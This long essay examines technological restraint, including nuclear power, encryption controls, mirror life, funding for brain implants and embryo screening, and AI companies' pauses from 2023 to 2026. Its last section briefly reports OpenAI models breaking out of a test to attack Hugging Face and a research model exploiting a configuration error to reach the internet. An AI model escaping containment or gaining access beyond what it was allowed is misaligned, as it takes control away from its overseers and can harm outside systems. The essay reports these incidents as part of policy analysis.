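To estimate what Americans gave up, AI Impacts assumes that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under different rules. Replacing coal with nuclear for 20% of the roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours the country uses each year would then save $16 billion annually. Cleaner air might also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year. But nuclear plants would save little money if they replaced natural gas, which has displaced much of America's coal.

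The German figures are more reliable because economists could study nuclear plants that had closed. Shutting half of the plants added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year by reducing nuclear waste and accident risk.

American nuclear reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists planned this or whether regulators simply had poor incentives. A regulator gets the blame for approving a plant that melts down, but not for a cheap power station that was never built. Nuclear power in the United States may therefore have been restrained without anyone deciding to restrain it.

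Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power lost its chance mainly because solar panels and batteries improved far more. This explains the present better than it explains 1980, when solar power was not yet a competitor. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so physics alone does not explain the high costs. If few companies build reactors, few learn to build them cheaply, so an early decision to limit construction can make the technology look worse later.

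Countries limited nuclear power without needing a treaty, and anyone could see whether a country was complying because a power station can't be hidden. Some of this restraint has recently weakened as electricity has become more valuable. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

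### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken him about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

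In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while officials kept copies of the keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and a researcher soon found a flaw. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released PGP, a strong encryption program, which spread abroad over the internet. MIT Press printed its code as a book, which people could legally export.

Barnett and colleagues cite this as an example of failed restraint. They are right that it failed, but some of their details are wrong. They write that the government prosecuted developers, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and never charged him. They also write that the efforts collapsed within five years, but the government did not lift most of the export limits until January 2000.

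Software companies, civil liberties groups and courts helped end the US export controls on encryption. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that keeping the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Online shops and banks needed encryption immediately and had no substitute for it. Foreign programmers could write it themselves, and the government could not detect copies crossing the border.

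The controls did leave one lasting security flaw in web software. Programmers had built in the weak export version of encryption, and much of that code was still there in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### Mirror life

The newest case is the mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist. Many molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and they asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence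 showed it would be safe.

Some signatories had been working toward mirror cells themselves, so they gave up something they wanted. But the proposal preserves most of the payoffs available during development. Individual mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down, and chemists can make these molecules without a mirror cell. Only a few groups could try to build a mirror cell, and they depend on grants.

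Geoengineering shows that scientists can hold back research on a technology, and that their restraint may be easily undone. AI Impacts reports that a taboo kept most climate scientists away from the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. It is too early to call mirror life a successful case of restraint, because nobody has yet been able to create it and chosen not to.

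### Testing the rule about substitutes

The entries in this table are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change some of them.

| Case | Size of payoff | Speed | Substitutes | Capable actors | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Slow | Good | Some laboratories | Hard before a birth | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable editing | Small now, perhaps large later | Slow | Good for disease, poor for enhancement | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Three births, then a pause |
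| Biological weapons | Disputed | Medium | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Many states | Hard | Little use, secret Soviet program |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Medium | An ally's protection | Dozens of states | Fairly easy | Nine owners |
| Nuclear power | Large | Slow | Good | Dozens of states | Very easy | Varies by country |
| Encryption | Large | Quick | None | Any good programmer | Nearly impossible | Controls failed |
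| Mirror life | Unknown | Slow | Good | None yet | Unknown | Undecided |

The rule fits cloning, gene editing, nuclear power and encryption. The Montreal Protocol also fits, except that companies developed most of the substitutes for CFCs only after governments had agreed to restrict them.

Biological weapons fit less well with the rule that countries are easier to restrain when they have a good substitute for a weapon. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, yet it violated the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale. Good substitutes evidently do not guarantee restraint if nobody can check compliance.

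Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for the rule, although Barnett and colleagues use them as their main example of a technology that people could not control. Most of the states that could have built the bomb have not, even though it is, as Barnett and colleagues say, orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives. They are right that the weapons exist and that their owners kept them. They could answer that many of the states without the bomb had no dangerous enemy. This is true of Australia, but not of South Korea or Taiwan, which both gave up programs under American pressure. They could also answer that American protection was a substitute for the bomb, but the United States provided that protection deliberately, as part of its effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

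Encryption and nuclear weapons both offered something that no rival product could, but the outcomes were very different. Anyone can copy encryption software in seconds without being noticed, whereas a uranium plant takes years to build and inspectors know what to look for. The number of capable actors and the ease of detection therefore seem to matter about as much as the payoff, and a rule based on payoff alone leaves them out. AI could resemble either case, because training the most advanced models takes large, visible data centers, but a finished model is a file that can be copied.

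### Whether the rule could ever be wrong

Drago thinks nothing could refute the rule. If people develop a technology early through deliberate effort, as with the Moon landing, or could have developed one but did not, the rule's defenders can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. They are then inferring how useful each technology is from the order in which people developed it.

The criticism that payoffs are judged only in hindsight is too harsh in the case of nuclear power, because anyone in 1980 could look up the price of coal. It is fairer in the case of cloning, because Barnett and colleagues judged its payoff to be slow only after people had left it alone.

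Drago also argues that people can create substitutes, as governments and investors did by paying for renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. He overstates its success by saying it provides close to half of all electricity, since the world share in 2024 was about a third. But his basic point holds, and if restraint is possible wherever substitutes exist, people can do a good deal of steering by creating them.

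Defenders of the rule could answer the charge by writing down, before anyone decides about a technology, how much it would earn, for whom and how soon, and what the best alternative would cost. They would also have to say how large and how quick a payoff must be for restraint to fail, so that anyone could check the prediction.

A few forecasts from the time allow a rough version of this test. In 1973, America's Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20%. This shortfall is consistent with the rule, because coal and gas were available. The 1963 forecast of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with the rule, since officials who knew the alternatives well still expected many more states to want the bomb. The 1998 estimate for encryption supports the rule.

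Mirror life is a proper test of the rule because the outcome is still unknown. Its payoff looks slow and its substitutes good, so the rule predicts that restraint can work. If a laboratory builds a mirror bacterium, that would suggest curiosity and prestige can overcome restraint even when there is little payoff. Barnett and colleagues gave no date for their prediction about AI that replaces workers, so a long delay would not refute it.

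### What a few chosen cases can support

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always or never happens. Some states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, which shows that states don't always build a powerful weapon once they can. Even a determined superpower can't always hold back a technology, since the United States tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption and failed.

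The cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the technologies that tempted people. Suppose half of Maas's 160 candidates are genuine cases of restraint. If people were tempted by 200 technologies in all, they resisted 40% of them, but if they were tempted by 10,000, they resisted fewer than 1%. Researchers who look for restraint will also find it more often than those who pick cases for other reasons. RAND, for example, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and the internet would not appear on any list of refused technologies.

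Seven cases are also too few to separate the influence of five or six features. Slow payoffs, good substitutes and a small number of capable actors often occur together, so any of them might be the main reason a technology was refused, banned or delayed.

The evidence also covers a short period. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that most global pauses have lasted about 50 years, which is little evidence of whether one could last a thousand. Fifty years would still be long enough to change which technology arrives first, since it is twice the delay that enhanced researchers needed in the earlier example.

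Maas identifies several features that seem to have helped states and companies hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the goal, no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He finds these weak or absent in AI. Heritable enhancement has at least two of them: the path is long, and many countries forbid it. Technologies that might produce smarter people have so far been easier to restrain than AI, so restraint is more likely to widen AI's lead than to reduce it unless governments make a special effort to restrain AI.

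## Who funds, buys and regulates human augmentation today

Technologies that might produce smarter people have been easier to restrain than AI, but they still attract investors. Most of the money goes to companies that make brain implants for people who are ill or disabled. Companies that score embryos for future parents have raised far less, and the few that want to edit embryos cannot legally offer editing to parents in the United States, Britain or China.

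### Money for brain implants

The 31 companies in PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) have raised $4.32 billion, including commitments. Five of them account for about two-thirds of the total.

| Company | Total raised | Largest round | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | $650 million, June 2025 | Electrode threads in the brain |
| Science Corporation | $703 million | $400 million, November 2026 | A chip under the retina |
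| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | $250 million, September 2026 | Electrode film on the brain's surface |
| Synchron | $325 million | $200 million, November 2025 | Electrodes in a blood vessel |
| Merge Labs | $252 million | $252 million, January 2026 | Ultrasound |

Eight of the 31 companies raised about $1.1 billion between July and November 2026, a quarter of the total. At least eight of the 31 are Chinese and have raised more than $800 million together, so an American regulator that refused every application could slow the field but not end it.

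The total overstates spending on making people smarter. Some of the companies stimulate the brain to treat disease, and Science Corporation's chip is for people who are losing their sight. Alexander's *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* put investment at about $2 billion in the two years to June 2026. Investors hoped to help millions of people with neurological disorders, in an American market that could reach $400 billion.

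If the device and the operation together cost $100,000, a $400 billion market would need four million patients. About 300,000 Americans live with spinal cord injuries and 30,000 with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes people. The forecast therefore depends on reaching people with more common conditions, such as stroke.

Merge Labs is the main exception to the medical pattern. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and OpenAI invested an undisclosed amount. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, the company wants to improve human abilities by combining biological and artificial intelligence, using ultrasound to reach more neurons with less invasive devices. Some investors will evidently fund a distant goal, but they may also expect a medical product along the way, since a device that safely reaches many neurons would interest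 hospitals long before it could enhance intelligence.

### Who has an implant, and for what

Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Before the implant, he operated a computer with a stick in his mouth. In *The Merge*, Vance describes a man who wanted to play video games again, liked the idea of becoming a cyborg, and hoped that experiments on him would help others. For someone in his position, control of a cursor can be worth brain surgery. Within weeks, some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain, and engineers had to change their software to restore his control.

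Neuralink's number of users has grown slowly. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 trial participants at the end of January 2026. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company had worked with more than 30 people by November 2026. Elon Musk, the company's founder, had forecast in July 2024 that about a thousand people would have implants by 2026. Investors have put in roughly $40 million for each participant, which makes sense only if they expect a far larger market later.

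Neuralink was founded ten years ago and still has no implant it can sell. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek permission to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes that the implant remains experimental and that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

Regulators have approved other companies' devices, all for medical use. For decades, doctors have treated Parkinson's tremor with deep brain stimulators. Precision Neuroscience won American clearance in 2025 for an electrode film that surgeons may leave on the brain for up to 30 days. PL Neuro reports that Science Corporation has received a European safety mark and that Neuracle has reached a milestone with China's medical regulator. Neuracle's implant helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects with a powered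 glove.

Medical need determines which parts of the brain engineers work on. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists trials for people who cannot move their limbs, people who have great difficulty speaking and, in a trial that has yet to start, people with severe vision loss. Engineers therefore work on the areas that control movement, speech and sight, where patients can quickly tell whether the device helps. None of these trials tests whether an implant improves memory or reasoning.

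This is the interim payoff that Vinge hoped for in 1993, and it finances electrodes, surgical robots and software that an enhancement device would also need. But it doesn't pay anyone to find out which signals would help a healthy person think, and a company could serve every paralyzed patient without learning that.

### What would have to change before healthy people got implants

An implant for healthy people would have to do something that a phone or an earpiece cannot, and be much safer than today's implants. If one operation in fifty caused a serious infection or bleed, many people who cannot move or speak might accept that risk, but few healthy people would take it to look things up a little faster.

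American rules also favor patients. The FDA's "breakthrough" program offers faster review only to devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Neuralink's vision implant entered the program in 2024. Medicare pays to treat illness and injury, and private insurers have similar rules, so a healthy buyer would have to pay for the device, the surgery and any later repairs.

None of this bans enhancement. The FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic surgery and lasers to correct the vision of people who would rather not wear glasses, so it does let healthy people take surgical risks for things they want. American doctors may also use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed. Once an implant is on sale for paralysis, the first healthy user might need only a willing surgeon, hospital and supplier. Fear of lawsuits would probably restrain all three. If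 they went ahead anyway, healthy people could start getting implants without any public body having decided that they should.

### What parents pay for embryo scores

Parents can already buy embryo selection. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that Genomic Prediction, whose early investors included Altman, began selling polygenic embryo tests in 2019. Nucleus Genomics, now the best-known seller, had raised about $32 million by January 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. Nucleus's backers include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm. Neuralink has raised almost forty times as much as Nucleus. Embryo companies need less money because they do not perform surgery or run long clinical trials before their first sale.

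Prices vary widely:

- Nucleus charged $5,999 when it launched its embryo service in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By December the price was $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, as reported in Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*.
- Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, so ten embryos cost $25,000.
- Herasight charges $50,000 for any number of embryos, according to Lead Pakistan's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos*, a copy of a report in the *Guardian*.

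Parents also have to pay for IVF, which starts at around $15,000 per cycle in the United States. D'Agostino puts Nucleus's package of IVF and screening at about $40,000.

Private companies do not have to publish customer numbers, so outsiders cannot reliably say how many couples have used these scores. Only couples using IVF can use them, and IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total. Even if all those parents had used a score that added five IQ points to their child's expected result, the average for that year's babies would have risen by only 0.13 points. At present, the scores can matter to individual families without noticeably changing the abilities of a whole generation.

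Sales figures would not measure how much parents want intelligence in particular, because a couple who worry about a disease in the family may get an IQ score in the same report. Nucleus's latest product has 35 models, including ones for breast cancer, schizophrenia, height, baldness and IQ, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

Some demand comes from competition between parents. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes how Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby", in a city where parents already compete for places at day care. Fechtel worries that parents will feel they have to use such services to be responsible. Each couple chooses freely, but the services become harder to refuse if they think other people's children will have an advantage. Dafoe described a similar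 pressure between states.

### Doctors' advice and the ruling on Nucleus's advertising

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main American society of fertility doctors, announced in December 2025 that its ethics and practice committees had found polygenic embryo screening not ready for clinical use (ASRM 2025). Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), adds that doctors should not use the screening to select nonmedical traits. ACMG, the society of American medical geneticists, had already concluded in *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection* that "the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence".

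These societies can advise clinics but cannot forbid them to offer a test. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a patient who paid Nucleus about $10,000. Her clinic offers the test and leaves the decision to patients. A clinic that refuses to offer it may lose couples to a competitor. The societies' view may have more effect on insurers, which seldom pay for tests that doctors consider unproven, and on courts if disappointed parents sue.

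In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, found that Nucleus's marketing overstated the accuracy of its IVF service for disease risk, height, IQ and eye color, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that the watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which of several embryos will be the smartest, because the company's evidence did not show that it could.

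The ruling is compatible with a real average gain. By the earlier calculation, a score with the accuracy Nucleus reports would pick the smarter of two siblings only about 64% of the time, and it would pick the smartest of ten embryos less often. A company could therefore honestly advertise an average gain of several points, but it could not honestly claim to know which embryo is best.

The watchdog has little power because companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, although it can refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency that can go to court. Nucleus said it would appeal, and a week after the decision it announced its new score with the claim about 14 IQ points. New York's transit authority had intervened more directly the year before. According to Freedom Bunker, it rejected the slogans "Have a girl" and "Have a boy" but accepted "IQ is 50% genetic".

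No US federal law prohibits parents from choosing an embryo by its predicted intelligence. A 2024 FDA rule would have extended the agency's control over tests that laboratories develop themselves, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. In practice, parents, clinics and companies decide, and the advertising watchdog judges what the companies may promise.

### Britain and Germany

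British law prohibits clinics from choosing embryos by polygenic score, even for disease. Julia Chain, who leads the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the British fertility regulator, explains why in *HFEA Chair Julia Chain on what genomics mean for fertility treatment*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lists the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, and a polygenic score does not meet any of them because it cannot identify a particular risk. Better scores might weaken this argument for some diseases, but they would not help a couple who wanted a child with a higher IQ, since an ordinary IQ is not an illness.

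The regulator also doubts that the tests are useful. HFEA's *SCAAC meeting papers June 2026* (2026) note that scores are more informative about populations than about individuals, and that a person's absolute risk of a disease is usually small even when the relative risk is raised. Thompson, in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, warns that screening may reduce a couple's overall chance of having a baby by leaving them with fewer embryos they are willing to use.

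British couples have found a way around the ban. Under data protection law, they can demand their embryos' raw genetic data and send it to an American company for scoring. British clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer, and couples can use the scores to answer without having to explain their choice. In BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, Cristina Hickman, the founder of a London clinic, doubts that a judge would make a couple accept a different embryo.

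The prohibition therefore restricts doctors more than patients. BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* calls it illogical that patients may obtain the scores while British clinicians may not help them understand them. Clinics would gain business if the law changed, so their arguments call for some caution, but the objection is reasonable because a couple who misunderstand a score might discard a healthy embryo for very little benefit.

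German law is stricter about the test itself. Doctors may test an embryo only when the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or to look for serious damage that would probably lead to miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics committee must approve each case. Most German couples therefore never get the genetic data that British couples send abroad, though those who can afford it can still travel to a foreign clinic.

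### Companies that want to edit embryos

Altman has also backed Preventive, a start-up that researches embryo editing and announced about $30 million in funding in 2025. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is another backer. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had edited early human embryos with much less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, who led the work, said the method was not ready for use in reproduction. D'Agostino notes that Nucleus's chief clinical officer was a co-author of the study, so a company that sells embryo selection already has a link to research on editing.

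United States law restricts embryo editing indirectly. Since late 2015, Congress has used a clause in its annual budgets to bar the FDA from considering any application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Another budget clause denies federal funds to research that destroys embryos, but researchers may still edit embryos in a laboratory with private money where state law allows it. Congress has to renew both clauses, so either could lapse without a new law in favor of embryo editing.

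Britain prohibits clinics from implanting edited embryos, and China made doing so a crime in 2021, after the He Jiankui case. Investors in Preventive are therefore paying for a product that no clinic in any of these three countries may legally use. Their money can still affect the law, because if private research makes editing safer, the safety argument for the bans will weaken and legislators will have to decide whether they object to enhancement itself.

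### Philanthropy for a route that pays late

Investors have little reason to fund enhancement that adds much more than a few IQ points, because the research could take decades and the customers would then be children. Donors can wait longer. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a grant round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment and planned to give $2 million to $4 million. Several recommenders assess the applications, and the funder makes the final decision.

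Benson-Tilsen is one of the recommenders, although he does not speak for the fund. He wants methods that would let people become geniuses if they chose to, and is much less interested in small gains. He looks for neglected problems next to well-funded fields. For example, fertility researchers are trying to make eggs from ordinary cells, and a donor could pay for the extra work needed to combine that technique with repeated selection. He also thinks a project that ignored ethics and public opinion would lose talent, funding and regulators' goodwill.

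The planned grants are tiny compared with commercial investment, and Science Corporation's November round was 100 to 200 times as large. If a small laboratory costs $500,000 a year, $4 million would fund eight for one year. That could keep research on a neglected idea going or show that the idea doesn't work, but it could not pay for the decades of development and safety testing that would follow. In the earlier example of staged and distant routes, one patient funder was enough because the whole distant route cost only 10. Nobody knows what strong enhancement would cost, and a donor who pays for the first experiments still needs someone else to pay for the rest.

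Several of these funders also have large interests in AI. Altman runs OpenAI, Musk founded the AI company xAI, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Money made from AI could therefore speed up augmentation, if its owners choose to spend it that way. A few very rich people have unusual influence over augmentation because their personal interest can keep them funding it when ordinary investors would leave.

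### Who can say no

| | Brain implants | Embryo selection | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Investors | Investors | Investors and research donors |
| Who can block use | Medical regulators, hospitals | Legislators in Britain and Germany, individual clinics in the United States | Legislators |
| Who pays for use | Insurers, if they accept the device | Parents | Nobody, legally |
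| Who makes the final choice | Patients | Parents | Nobody, legally |

Differences in national rules have affected brain implants, embryo scoring and heritable editing in different ways. Neuralink runs trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, but it needs each country's permission to operate on people there. Embryo scoring has partly moved out of Britain because genetic data, like encryption software, crosses borders easily. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings in the UK Biobank, a database that British public bodies and charities paid for, and now sells a service that British clinics are not allowed to use. Bans on heritable editing seem to have held since He Jiankui's case. No births from new attempts have been confirmed, though a determined couple and clinic could keep such a birth secret.

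The products companies sell today fit the idea that research follows early payoffs, but the industry is too young to tell whether they will lead to strong enhancement. PL Neuro chose which companies to include in its index and describes the coverage as partial, and companies announce new funding more readily than failures. The industry can also change within months. Active Technology, a Chinese company founded in 2026, had raised $118 million by November.

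It is also too early to tell how much Britain's ban has achieved. A few couples have evaded it by getting scores from abroad, but the cost, the effort or their doctor's silence may have put others off. Regulators could find out by surveying IVF patients in Britain and the United States every few years. If British couples kept using the tests far less than American couples with similar incomes and views on the tests, the ban would probably have prevented many purchases rather than just sending them abroad.

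## Who has steered AI development, 2023 to 2026

Investors in brain implants are still waiting for a device that a healthy person would buy. AI companies have had paying customers for years, yet by 2026 some of their leaders were pausing training and asking for laws to slow the companies down. The years since 2023 are therefore a test of whether anyone can hold back a technology with quick and very large payoffs.

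### Revenue and investment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion that July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). In October 2025 the company projected $20 billion to $26 billion for the following year, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. By the end of July 2026 the figure had passed $65 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, from a Chinese business daily. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

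This revenue doesn't cover every company's costs. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and had an operating loss of $12.3 billion, so its customers paid for only about 35% of what it spent. Investors paid for the rest because they expected much larger profits later. Early sales therefore matter partly because investors take them as evidence that those profits will come.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, $230 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025. Early in 2026 they told investors to expect about $650 billion for the year, most of it for data centers. At that rate, they spend every two and a half days what the 31 brain-computer interface companies in PL Neuro's index have ever raised.

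Some of the $650 billion pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so money raised from investors is a fairer comparison. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is 19 times the total for the 31 companies. The smaller field would also be cheap to speed up. One percent of the four companies' 2026 spending would more than double all the money that brain-computer interface companies have ever raised.

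### AI that speeds up AI research

Another interim payoff of AI is that it helps produce better AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied this at Anthropic for about 11 weeks in 2026, where it had access to internal data and interviewed employees. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace had risen 1.9-fold. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If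 that is right, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI.

Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

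METR also pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot verify much of the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

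Some specialists had expected a much smaller speedup. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A company can get this payoff without any customers, because it can use a model it hasn't released to build the next one. Anthropic had not released the models behind its speedup, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Embryo companies have no comparable payoff. In the earlier example, if a doubled pace brought AI in year 5 instead of year 10, enhanced researchers would start work 30 years too late instead of 25.

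### Letters that asked for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

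According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had not supported slowing down in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to act coherently by themselves or to carry out serious cyberattacks. By this account, he needed to see dangerous capabilities before he would give anything up to avoid them.

In October 2025 the same institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* mentions that Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and one of the Pope's advisers backed the call. No company stopped its work. Most of the well-known supporters had no authority over a laboratory, so they had no development of their own to give up and could not make anyone else stop.

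The people who signed a third statement, in July 2026, had more power over the outcome because they worked at the laboratories. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate.

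Employees can also leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). Amodei was already worried about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision), so it isn't clear how much the resignation influenced him.

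### When companies held back

Companies have made several decisions that went against their immediate interests.

| Decision | Who decided | What the company gave up | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Amodei | An earlier launch | About a week | Prepared their own launches |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | Sales and part of its lead | February to June | Narrowed the gap, by Amodei's account |
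| Pause in some training, August 2026 | OpenAI | Training time | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No company named a model it would delay |
| Pause in training the best models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training time and internal use | 11 days | Anthropic released two models |
| Delay of the next model's training, November 2026 | Anthropic | Time on its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits on future AI |

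The first delay, of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was short, but Amodei found it painful. Anthropic's safety staff feared that the model might help people make biological weapons, and rivals were about to launch their own models. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at breaking into computer systems for a general release. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This combined a delay of a few months with a modest redesign. It was also a small case of differential technological development, because some defenders got the tool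 before most attackers did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing later that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and kept its largest planned run on hold afterward, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The pause came after its models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share code. The company also had early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Altman said the next release would still come soon and only later ones would be delayed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within about a month.

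In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training on October 1. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* puts the pause at 11 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI held back another model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests.

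On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so the company expected to recover part of the lost time.

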